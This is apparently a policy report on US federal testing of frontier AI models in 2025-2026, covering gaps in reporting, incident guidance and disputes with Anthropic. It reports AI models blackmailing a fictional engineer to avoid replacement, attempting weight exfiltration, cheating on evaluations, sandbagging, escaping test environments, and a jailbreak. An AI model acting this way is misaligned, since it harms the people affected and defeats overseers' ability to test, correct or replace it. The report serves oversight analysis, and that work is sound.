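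Some scores also need checking before anyone relies on them. The Center built a tool to search the records of its agent tests and found several cases of models cheating, which NIST published with examples. In some cases the model had obtained the solution, and in others it had exploited the way the test awarded points. Either would make a model look more capable than it was. The Center deserves credit for checking and for publishing what it found, but a count of evaluations alone can't show how many had this problem.

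Outside testing led OpenAI to patch ChatGPT Agent against seven attacks before launch, but British testers had found all seven. The Center's two findings led to a repair, apparently after launch. Anthropic did not say whether the institutes' results influenced its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which included classifiers that both governments had tested.

No company in these accounts postponed a release because of something the Center found. This is only weak evidence that it never happened, because a company that delayed a launch by a week to fix a problem would have little reason to announce it, and the delay would look like any other slipped schedule.

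## Which dangers and which developers does this channel miss?

The government's testers helped fix weaknesses in 2025, but they worked with two American companies and on a short list of dangers. No federal agency was responsible for receiving evidence that a model itself misbehaves. The channel also partly or wholly missed models that companies never released, most accidents after a release, and the products of every developer without an agreement.

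For each kind of finding, the position in 2025 was roughly this:

| Kind of finding | Federal recipient | Reporting required? | What the recipient could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | NNSA | No | Test models that developers gave it, and return a summary, guidance and risk indicators |
| Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | The Center | No | Test models, suggest fixes, bring in other agencies |
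| Misalignment | No agency by name | No | Nothing specific, though the Center's staff could run tests of their own |
| Models used only inside a company | No agency by name | No, once Trump had revoked order 14110 on 20 January | Test a model if the company offered it |
| Accidents after release | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, for cyber incidents only | Only for federal civilian agencies | Warn other likely targets |
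| Harms unrelated to weapons | No AI body, but ordinary regulators under general law | No duty specific to AI | Investigate companies that may have broken existing law |

No row contains a general duty on developers, so the rows differ mainly in whether an agency was responsible for handling the finding. In the last row, regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had stronger legal powers than the Center but no arrangement for seeing models before release.

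### Two findings that Anthropic published

Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 was its first model report to include a detailed assessment of misalignment. In the best-known test, Anthropic gave the model fictional emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. Anthropic also told the model, in its standing instructions, to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

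The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values, according to a passage from the report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Willison also highlights an episode in which Anthropic's testers tricked the model into trying to smuggle out a backup of its weights.

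Anthropic designed the scenario to see whether blackmail would occur, so the 84% rate doesn't indicate how often Claude would blackmail someone in an office. Fortune (2025) acknowledged that the test was contrived but still interpreted the result as showing that a model with a survival-like goal and no ethical alternative is capable of unethical strategic reasoning.

In June, Anthropic reported similar tests on 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and itself. Models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes chose blackmail or helped with corporate espionage when they had no other way to reach their goals. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use of any company's models. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of how people react to such descriptions, includes Anthropic's text.

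*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a range of misalignment whose most severe form is persistent malign goals incompatible with human safety or control. Studies have not shown that deployed frontier models have such goals. In the worst current cases, which are less severe, a model exploits a loophole, conceals information or does harm because this advances a goal it was given or learned in training. An agency that received the blackmail result in May 2025 would therefore have had a repeatable demonstration under artificial conditions, with no known victim.

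### Did "demonstrable risks" exclude misalignment?

The two governments' tests of Claude Opus 4's autonomy measured capability, and a model can be very good at working alone without ever acting against the people it works for. In published accounts, neither government was responsible for following up the blackmail result.

The main reason to read Lutnick's June 2025 phrase as an exclusion is its context, since all three examples in the Commerce Department's statement concern people misusing a model. The Center's later priorities also support this reading. A March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026), lists five focus areas. Two concern the adoption of American AI, at home and abroad, and the others are competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. A test for deception could perhaps fit under secure deployment, but no area mentions a model that acts against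 its user.

If "demonstrable" means that a tester can show the behaviour in an existing model, the blackmail result qualifies more easily than some of the risks on Lutnick's list. Anyone with access to Claude Opus 4 could have repeated the blackmail test by writing similar emails and counting the threats. A model's contribution to a nerve agent is much harder to demonstrate, because no responsible tester will follow the recipe to the end.

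The research the Center's staff did is better evidence than either reading of the phrase. They worked on agent hijacking and developed new attacks with the British institute. This was security research, because a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions.

Their work on cheating came closer to misalignment. At the end of November 2025, Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post on the Center's research blog, discussed models that exploit loopholes in tests. Developers train many models by rewarding success, and a model can learn to collect the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The post on NIST's site cites several cases from outside the government:

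- METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, saw models modify the tests or the scoring code to get a higher mark.
- Scale AI caught models looking up the answers online, and found that blocking one website where many benchmarks are available cut performance by about 15%.
- Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built tasks that no one could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

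A model that rewrites its own test is acting against the intentions of the person who set it, so these are misalignment findings in the ordinary sense. Hamin and Edelman set that question aside because their purpose was accurate measurement. They considered whether the model had violated the evaluator's intent, not what the model itself intended, and called models' willingness to break the spirit of an instruction "a separate and important issue".

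After the reset, the Center's staff could still examine misbehaving models and publish their views, apparently without interference, but they studied the misbehaviour as a source of wrong scores. The public record contains no invitation for developers to submit a result like Anthropic's and no indication of who would assess one. Lutnick seems to have left misalignment unassigned without forbidding work on it, but a company deciding where to send a finding is in nearly the same position as if he had forbidden it.

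Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims users did not intend), noticed this gap. When NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents, Apollo urged it to speed up the science of misalignment evaluation. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarises the submission. Apollo would gain from more of this testing, but its reasons are also relevant to the Center's core work.

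One behaviour Apollo Research wants tested is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately answers questions incorrectly. If the chatbot in the nerve-agent example could tell a test from a real conversation and gave poor advice only in tests, the Center's chemists would wrongly conclude that it was of little use to a poisoner. Cheating, by contrast, inflates scores. The policy group ARI also concluded that frontier models in 2025 showed more evidence of abilities that may complicate testing before release. Even a government that cares only about weapons therefore needs someone to check whether the model is answering honestly.

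Even at Anthropic, the finding that Claude Opus 4 could deceive and blackmail had little to do with the model's official risk rating. The company put the model at Level 3 on its four-point scale largely because of what it might contribute to nuclear and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025).

### Models that stay inside a company

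NIST has described the voluntary agreements as giving access to major new models before and after their public release. That leaves it unclear whether they cover a model that a company trains, uses for its own research or programming, and never sells. The company might treat the model as permanently "before release" and offer it to the Center, or treat it as outside the agreement. Order 14110 would have been clearer, because it required the companies it covered to report on their training plans and on who held the weights, whether or not a product followed. When Trump revoked it, the government lost its only legal means of learning about such a model in the ordinary course of development.

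A model can do harm before anyone outside the company may use it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that during the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from testing environments and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred. Some of the models may already have been on sale in another form, but the harm came from testing, and access timed to a product launch does little to prevent such harm.

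Pre-release access can also add slightly to the risk. Companies often give evaluators versions with reduced safeguards, and each additional place one runs needs its own containment. The public descriptions of the agreements do not specify who is responsible if a model escapes during a government test.

### Accidents after release

The channel can miss an incident in which a company's released agent breaks into a supplier's computer because that is the quickest way to finish an ordinary task, with no attacker involved and nobody making a weapon. CISA is the obvious federal agency to report this to, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* reports that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA as of November 2026. The agency encouraged everyone else to do so voluntarily.

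Congress meant to change this with a 2022 law. Organisations that run critical infrastructure will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would bring these requirements into effect. It sent a final version to the White House a year later, and the review was still pending on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

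The rule would fill only part of the gap. It mainly places a duty on the organisation that suffers the incident, such as a water utility, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The agent's developer or operator is more likely to have records that explain why it acted as it did. Until the White House approves the text, people outside government can't be sure whether any AI developers would count as critical infrastructure.

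CISA's own voluntary form is also poorly suited to this kind of incident. The version introduced in November 2026 has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and it classifies activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a framework for describing adversaries' behavior. Someone reporting the agent in the example could describe what happened to the supplier's computer, but would find it harder to record that the agent had no hostile operator and had simply exceeded its instructions.

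CISA does not handle accidents that involve no hacking, such as a wrong medical dose or a payment to the wrong person. After the reset, the Center had no role in harms to privacy or from discrimination. These are probably the least serious omissions, because existing regulators and courts can deal with many such harms, although usually only after someone has suffered them.

### Developers without an agreement

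As far as is publicly known, the Center had only ordinary customer access in 2025 to models from American developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's 16-model study shows some of what an outsider can learn about competitors' models, but testers with ordinary access can learn little about what a determined misuser could get from them.

Public reports were an unreliable substitute. In May 2025, Fortune wrote that Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism in recent months for late or missing reports on their latest models. OpenAI's agreement gave the Center a possible way to learn about its model anyway. Google had no such arrangement, so when its report was late, the government may have had to wait for it as the public did.

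Voluntary agreements with the largest companies also miss smaller, specialised developers. A biotechnology company could train a modest model mainly on genetic sequences and produce a tool more useful for designing a pathogen than any general chatbot. The lower computing threshold for biological models in Biden's order was presumably meant to catch such cases. The June 2025 statement allows the Center to sign agreements with any private developer, but the Center would have to know the company existed, and the company would have to be willing to sign.

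### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. Two of the channel's main safeguards, monitoring and repair, then largely stop working. Conversations take place on the user's own machine, so a tool like the nuclear classifier can't check them unless the user installs it. The developer can publish a corrected version of the model but cannot take back the old one.

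Access before release could be valuable for open-weight models, perhaps more than for any other kind, since it is the last chance for a warning to change the outcome. OpenAI had an agreement with the Center when it published gpt-oss in 2025, so the Center could in principle have examined that model first. Meta and DeepSeek, which also publish weights, had no agreement. Testers would have to assess modified versions as well as the original, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals or train it further on specialised material. Results for the original version alone may be out of date within weeks.

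After a model is released, the Center can warn people, as it did with DeepSeek in a notice that NIST addressed partly to application developers and consumers. A warning works well for a weakness such as agent hijacking, because a business can choose another product, but it works badly for weapons. If the Center found that a downloadable model gave excellent advice on nerve agents, announcing this would mostly inform the people it was worried about. It would be more useful to tell other agencies in confidence, so that they could tighten defences elsewhere, for example on the sale of chemical ingredients. That might help a great deal, but the model would still be as dangerous as before.

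### The case for a narrow remit

The government has good reasons to concentrate on weapons. Testing models for nuclear risks depends on Restricted Data, and only people with current intelligence know how a particular group is trying to obtain a pathogen. By contrast, Anthropic needed no security clearance to find that its model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test. It used the model and some invented emails, and it could publish the result for other researchers to examine and criticise. On this view, misalignment findings lacked a federal recipient because they were the findings that least needed one.

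The Center also had little money and few staff. If it had taken on deception, discrimination and privacy as well as three kinds of attack, it might have done all of them badly.

The argument is weakest where it relies on publication. Anthropic chose to publish the blackmail test, but a competitor with a worse result could have withheld it without breaking any federal rule. Private evaluators are only a partial remedy. According to Johnson, critics complain that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a small group of little-known nonprofits and research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research. Defence and intelligence agencies, as buyers, also need to know whether a model will follow orders, and Apollo addressed its advice on scheming tests partly to them. If a model can sandbag, the government's weapons experts cannot fully trust their own results without some work on misalignment.

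A second defence of this narrow scope is political. The Center kept its main functions through Lutnick's reset after dropping the subjects easiest to associate with the previous administration. NNSA's partnership with Anthropic, which had only ever covered weapons, survived too. A body that also covered discrimination and machine autonomy might well have fared worse.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a Center with a wider remit, and the companies' wish to keep a single federal partner may have protected the Center just as much. By October 2026, after a summer of break-ins, agencies under the same administration were publishing advice on AI agents that escape human control. They presented it as cybersecurity, so agencies could evidently address the subject in that form. The narrow remit may have helped the Center get through 2025 without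 being permanently necessary.

### The October 2026 guidance on uninstructed agents

On 16 October 2026, NIST's Center (by then CAISSI), the National Security Agency and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a set of ten voluntary practices. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST described it as progress on a recommendation in the July 2025 Action Plan to make AI part of existing incident-response doctrine. The advice on agents therefore appeared almost 15 months after the White House asked for work in this area.

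The three agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit limits or the measures that ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The agencies class misbehavior caused by a planted instruction as instructed, so the definition excludes the hijacking that the Center studied in 2025. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

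An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system, but here the AI system is the source of the harm, which need not involve computers. NIST, NSA and CISA mention unauthorised financial transactions and agents that manipulate physical equipment. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) gave examples closer to the summer's events, such as agents that move sensitive data out of a system or exploit vulnerabilities to gain access.

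Much of the agencies' advice is about containment. They advise developers to give agents only the access a task needs, to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often, and to watch for channels through which agents could copy their own weights. They also warn against leaving the monitoring entirely to other AI systems. According to Johnson, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that month that frontier companies had come to do almost exactly that, because people cannot read the volume of data the tests produce.

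One recovery practice deals directly with misalignment. If an incident happens during training, developers should recover without reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect in future. This is difficult because a model penalised whenever its monitors catch it might learn to avoid the monitors.

According to the National Law Review, companies should first meet their existing legal obligations and notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised. They may then voluntarily share information about incidents and near-misses with the Center and the NSA, focusing on the unsanctioned actions and why they happened. This gives developers two named federal recipients for at least one class of misalignment finding, which they did not have in 2025.

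The guidance is most useful for models inside companies. It is for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and Hale (2026) notes in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it is especially for models not yet deployed and those with reduced safeguards. It applies whether or not a company has an agreement with the Center. It is vaguer about accidents after release, since the agencies write only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy agents. It is of little use for downloadable models, because their developers usually cannot see what an agent did on someone else's computer.

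It also deals with events more than with tendencies, as the blackmail test shows. Nobody had told Claude to blackmail anyone, and the definition does include actions during an evaluation. But Anthropic had built the scenario to see whether the behaviour would appear, the engineer did not exist, and the model did not bypass any real control. A company could reasonably decide that it had no incident or near-miss to report. Still, an agency would want to know about a tendency that appears in 84% of runs before a real incident occurs.

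The NSA "strongly" encourages organisations to adopt the advice, but it creates no duty and gives the recipients no new powers. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, in which case courts, insurers and customers might enforce parts of it indirectly. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. The advice does cover victims, even those whose systems an agent only passed through on its way to another target. But because it is voluntary, it gives them no right to a warning.

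NIST plans more work on the remaining cases. In its slides for a May 2026 workshop, it proposed recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction, with a focus on harm to national security and public safety. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice of 2 November, announced the resulting report and listed incident information-sharing among the subjects for future work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency was by then considering a two-part revision of its main incident-response guide. The first part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI. The second, on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, was only a possibility.

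## How did the channel hold up in the disputes of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic were still submitting models to the Center in June 2026, more than three months after President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's technology. The nuclear side of the channel may have fared worse, because the Energy Department began reviewing its dealings with Anthropic and does not appear to have announced the outcome. The Center lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of models. In June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for more than two weeks, reportedly after the government had tested and approved one of them.

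### The February order and the nuclear work

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, not about any dangerous-capability finding. The company would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which already used Claude on classified networks, wanted access for "all lawful purposes", according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). A Pentagon spokesman said it was a false narrative that the department wanted either use. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) cites a Washington Post account in which the dispute came to a head over whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack.

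On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for an agreement, Trump told every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", but gave agencies six months to phase it out. The General Services Administration, which manages government-wide contracts, ended its deal with the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the government had never before applied to an American company. The Pentagon formally did so on 4 March (Arms Control Today, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The move could force other government contractors to give up Claude (O'Brien and Toropin, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, 2026).

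Amodei also said officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company remove its limits. Biden had relied on the same law in 2023 to make developers report dangerous capabilities. Amodei objected that the government could not sensibly call Claude both a security risk and essential to national security.

Shortly after Trump's announcement, Sam Altman said OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. If the Pentagon could accept those terms from OpenAI, its quarrel with Anthropic was probably more about who would set the limits than what they were.

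Trump's order reached the nuclear work because it covered all use of Anthropic's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". Read literally, that includes red-teaming, since NNSA's testers have to run Claude to test it. In *Can your lab still use Claude?*, Buntz (2026) found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep the model. Lawrence Livermore, one of the weapons laboratories, had already rolled out Claude.

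The classifier was the part of the partnership least exposed to the review. Anthropic had listed the classifier's development among its "past projects" when it announced a wider research partnership with the department in December 2025. The company runs the classifier on its own traffic and already had NNSA's list of risk indicators, so it could keep using both without the agency's help. Improving them would be harder, because NNSA would have to supply any new indicators and confirm that a revised classifier still matched the agency's judgment.

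Red-teaming was more vulnerable because Anthropic has no substitute for testers who can compare a model's answers with Restricted Data. Anthropic was also the only developer publicly known to have NNSA test its models, so a review of Anthropic's contracts put the whole known nuclear channel in doubt.

Neither side appears to have said whether the testing stopped. Anthropic's public reports would not have shown a halt, since they had never specified which models NNSA examined. The six months ran out on 27 August. NNSA could have argued that testing a model for danger is different from relying on it and should be exempt, and the Center's experience suggests that the administration might have accepted this. A spokesperson told Axios in May that the Center's partnership with Anthropic was ongoing, and in June Rozen, Acharya and Shakil still named the company among those submitting models to the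 Center.

The same presidential order seems to have left the Center's testing alone but put the Energy Department's under review. The Center's agreement was about testing and research, whereas the Energy Department was also a customer, with scientists using Claude for their own work. The department's review of all its dealings with Anthropic therefore included the safety partnership. When a developer sells to an agency that tests its models, any commercial dispute could put the testing at risk.

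Relations later improved. iTnews reported in *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* that Trump had praised the company for responding "very quickly" and "responsibly". On 8 October, Anthropic pledged $150 million over three years to give researchers at more than 15 federal agencies access to Claude, as the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape reported in *Anthropic Backs U.S. Genesis Mission With $150 Million to Expand Claude AI*. The pledge builds on Anthropic's partnership with the Energy Department, so the review probably did not end in a complete break. But the pledge is for scientific research, which the department could welcome without resuming nuclear tests.

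### The June directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in the second week of June. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic had at first limited it to selected partners. Fable is a version with extra guardrails for the public. The government acted against both within days:

- **11 June.** Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told administration officials that gaps in the models' guardrails could help hackers find security flaws, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic Fights to Bring Most Powerful AI Models Back Online*.
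- **12 June, 1 pm.** Officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models and cited a "national security threat" without details. Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays this from Axios, which had it from an unnamed source.
- **12 June, 5:21 pm.** Anthropic received a directive to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.
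- **14 June.** Leaders from companies including Nvidia and Adobe asked Washington to lift the controls.
- **Late June.** The Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to selected American organisations.
- **30 June.** The department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the legal basis in general terms, as an export control directive under "national security authorities". Export controls can apply inside the United States because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's country. The department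 enforces these rules with licences and penalties, so Anthropic could not decline the directive the way it could decline a suggestion from the Center.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the department had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to be sure of complying, and did not explain further. But a company that sells to the public does not normally know its users' nationalities and could hardly have checked them in an evening. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls for this. Officials who draft such a directive could probably foresee that a total shutdown was the quickest way to obey it.

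Anthropic's main objection was that the danger was not new. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that Amazon had found a jailbreak that the government believed gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Their simplicity is not reassuring, since more people can carry out a simple attack. The comparison with other models is a better argument, because withdrawing Fable would protect almost nobody if hackers could get the same help from a rival's model.

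The companies that wrote to Washington made the same point and added that programmers relied on the models to defend themselves against attackers using other systems. Some cybersecurity experts thought the shutdown could open bigger security holes than the models had. The signatories also warned that Chinese models were only months behind. These companies had commercial reasons to want the models back, but their argument can be checked by comparing a jailbroken Fable with other models on the same hacking tasks, much as the Center compared DeepSeek with American models in 2025. If the government made that comparison, it did not publish it at the time.

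The episode also undermines the main appeal of testing before release. Axios's source claimed that Anthropic had completed the government's pre-release tests and received approval to deploy Fable. The source probably represented the company, since they described what "we" did to understand the threat, and no official has publicly confirmed the claim. If it is true, the testers either missed the jailbreak or found something like it and did not think it serious. Any approval was probably informal, and it did not bind the officials who called Anthropic on 12 June.

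Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ended the dispute with a statement that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5 to ensure alignment across the US Government". He seems to have meant that some agencies had objected after others were satisfied. The Center's staff, who are part of his department, may well have done some of the analysis, but he did not credit them in the remarks Gold quotes.

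When government testers found jailbreaks in 2025, they gave the companies the details. In June 2026, Amazon, which sells access to Claude and also trains competing models, took a warning to senior administration officials. Anthropic says the letter it received did not specify the government's concern, so its engineers had less information than after an ordinary test.

A developer that finds a serious jailbreak in its own model now has a reason to hesitate before telling the government. The most likely result is still a quiet fix, as in every published case before June, but there is a small chance that someone outside the Center hears of the problem and shuts down a major product. The developer can reduce this risk by fixing the flaw before reporting it, but that delays the warning to other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

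OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure. The White House asked it to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI responded that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". Neither OpenAI nor the White House disclosed that the request had any legal force, but it came in the same month as the directive to Anthropic, which added to the pressure to comply.

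### The Center's directors and public reports

The Center's own troubles had begun in April, when a former Anthropic researcher took over as director and left within days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the White House abruptly asked him to resign, and that some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with his former employer. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News says he was fired. Chris Fall was director by May, when the Center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *Google, Microsoft ve xAI, ABD hükümetine yapay zeka modellerine erken erişim imkanı*. Fall was evidently the successor who, according to the Associated Press, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director.

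Hindustan Times reported that White House officials told the Center to take down its announcement of the May agreements while they finished the executive order that Trump signed in June. Rozen and colleagues noticed that the details had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. The agreements evidently continued. DonanımHaber reports a view that the three companies chose to cooperate partly to avoid being treated as Anthropic was, though none of them has given that as a reason. If fear did play a part, the February dispute may have helped bring new companies into the partnerships.

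Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told the Center to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the June order. Its staff continued to test models and work with other agencies. Hindustan Times reports that some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order gave a new group work that the Center was already doing. A national-security memorandum from the same week mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the Center. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said the whole administration was working closely together.

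Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The Associated Press found in November that the Center was still not publishing its research, although in October it had issued guidance with two other agencies on agents that escape human control. The restriction therefore seems to apply to results about particular models and not to general advice.

Developers probably lost little from this halt, since they receive their own results privately and the affected reports were mostly about Chinese systems. Businesses choosing a model lost more, as did outside researchers, who had used the published methods to debate whether the Center's tests were fair, as they did after the DeepSeek report.

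In the autumn, a plan emerged to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House, and staff were asked to report there informally. According to Reuters, a White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the Center's leaders closer.

Critics see a loss of independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, argued in the Associated Press story carried by ABC News that the administration was treating model safety as a national-security matter, to be handled with secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this approach overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

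There is some evidence that the Center lost independence. The White House removed a director, possibly because of where he used to work, and suppressed an announcement and a series of reports. But no one has publicly shown that officials changed a test result. The Center also had less independence to lose than critics imply, because it was already under a Cabinet secretary who had set its priorities and used its DeepSeek results to declare American dominance.

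Supporters of the change expect the Center to gain influence, and there is some reason to agree. In June, its staff were producing assessments while other officials wrote the rules for how the government would use them. If the Center's leaders work for Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, a worrying finding should at least reach people who can act on it. Companies including OpenAI lobbied to preserve the Center's role, which suggests they would rather deal with its testers than with security officials alone.

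Both readings could turn out to be right, since the Center could gain influence over decisions and lose the ability to tell the public what it found. Which matters more depends on whether the weaker part of the system is the Center's findings or officials' reactions to them. In June the government reacted forcefully within a day of receiving Amazon's warning. It needed speed less than it needed a technical judgment that other agencies and the company would trust, and critics of the move doubt that a White House office could supply one.

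Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights and technology nonprofit, raised a different worry with the Associated Press. He asked what role is left for government testing if the government encourages the largest companies to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside testers. The government still has a role in weapons-related testing because it has secret knowledge that private testers lack, but its role in the rest of the Center's work is less clear.

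### The order of American and British tests

US officials also reportedly asked companies to let American agencies test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. This is the least documented of the year's disputes, and it is unclear whether the request was a firm condition, a preference or a remark in a negotiation. No agency appears to have published a rule requiring this.

The order of testing would matter because time before a release is short. The British work that led OpenAI to repair ChatGPT Agent's safeguards before its 2025 launch took weeks. If American agencies now used most of the time available, the better-funded British team might see a model only when its developer had little time left to change it. Testing in parallel, as the two institutes had already done with Claude Opus 4, would avoid this.

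American officials could have legitimate reasons for wanting to examine a model first. They are responsible for protecting American networks, and they might want to know what a model can do before sharing a version without safeguards with another government. But the June directive went much further than that. On its face, its ban on access by foreign nationals covered British government testers, who could not have examined Fable 5 or Mythos 5 while it lasted without an exception from the Commerce Department. The same restriction would have applied to any foreign researchers on a company's own safety team.

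A company can refuse a request about the order of testing without breaking any known legal duty, but refusing may be harder than the request's terms suggest because the company also needs export permission and federal customers. Britain also has little protection, since its institute's early access to American models depends on the same companies' willingness to provide it.

### Voluntary terms and political pressure

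Several of these failures follow from the lack of a statute. Anthropic could not show what its reported approval for Fable meant, because no law defines an approval, sets a standard for it or obliges other agencies to respect it. Officials could halt the Center's reports with an instruction because no law required the Center to publish them. NNSA has no duty to test commercial models, so a review of purchases could also put its testing in doubt. A law could settle each of these points, for example by requiring nuclear-related tests of certain models even if the government has stopped buying from their developer.

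Trump's officials would have had much the same reasons to punish Anthropic if an AI regulator had existed, and they have put pressure on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial reactors under a statute and is formally independent. ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, after the commissioner had spoken about the importance of the agency's independence. It was the first such firing in the agency's history. More than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office. An Energy Department lawyer told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

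The Center lost its director and gained informal new superiors. Much the same happened at the nuclear regulator, so a statute would probably not have prevented these changes, though it would have made them slower and more visible. The president has to dismiss a commissioner openly. Reactor owners also still need a licence whoever the commissioners are, whereas developers kept supplying models voluntarily after the Center's director left.

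The June directive does not fit neatly into either category, because the Commerce Department was using legal powers it already had. Anthropic had to comply, yet it received 90 minutes' warning and, by its own account, no specific explanation. Anthropic lacked two protections, advance reasons and a published standard for judging the model. Congress could attach both to any power over AI models, including export controls, without requiring companies to report anything.

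## Would a legal duty to test and report work better?

A legal duty would probably have reached more developers in 2025 than the voluntary agreements did, and officials could have acted against a company that ignored a warning. It would not have made the tests better, because those depended on a few people with rare skills and on secrets that only the government holds. Its effect would also depend on whether the law required developers to open their models to government testers, required them to report their own findings, or let officials stop a release. The bills of 2025 and 2026 combine these provisions differently.

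### The case for voluntary partnership

The Trump administration is the main defender of voluntary testing. In his June 2026 order on AI security, Trump attributed American leadership partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House called Biden's approach top-down and said that Trump, by contrast, works "hand-in-hand with American industry", according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

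The best evidence for this view is how much OpenAI and Anthropic shared in 2025. OpenAI let British testers see the reasoning of its monitoring systems, and Anthropic's engineers spoke to government testers daily at critical times. Biden's revoked reporting duty would have produced accounts of test results, which a company facing penalties for a wrong answer would probably have sent through its lawyers first. It could also have encouraged companies to test less, since they had to report only on testing they had done. But OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers that volunteered, so their openness is weak evidence of how Meta or xAI would have behaved with or without a law.

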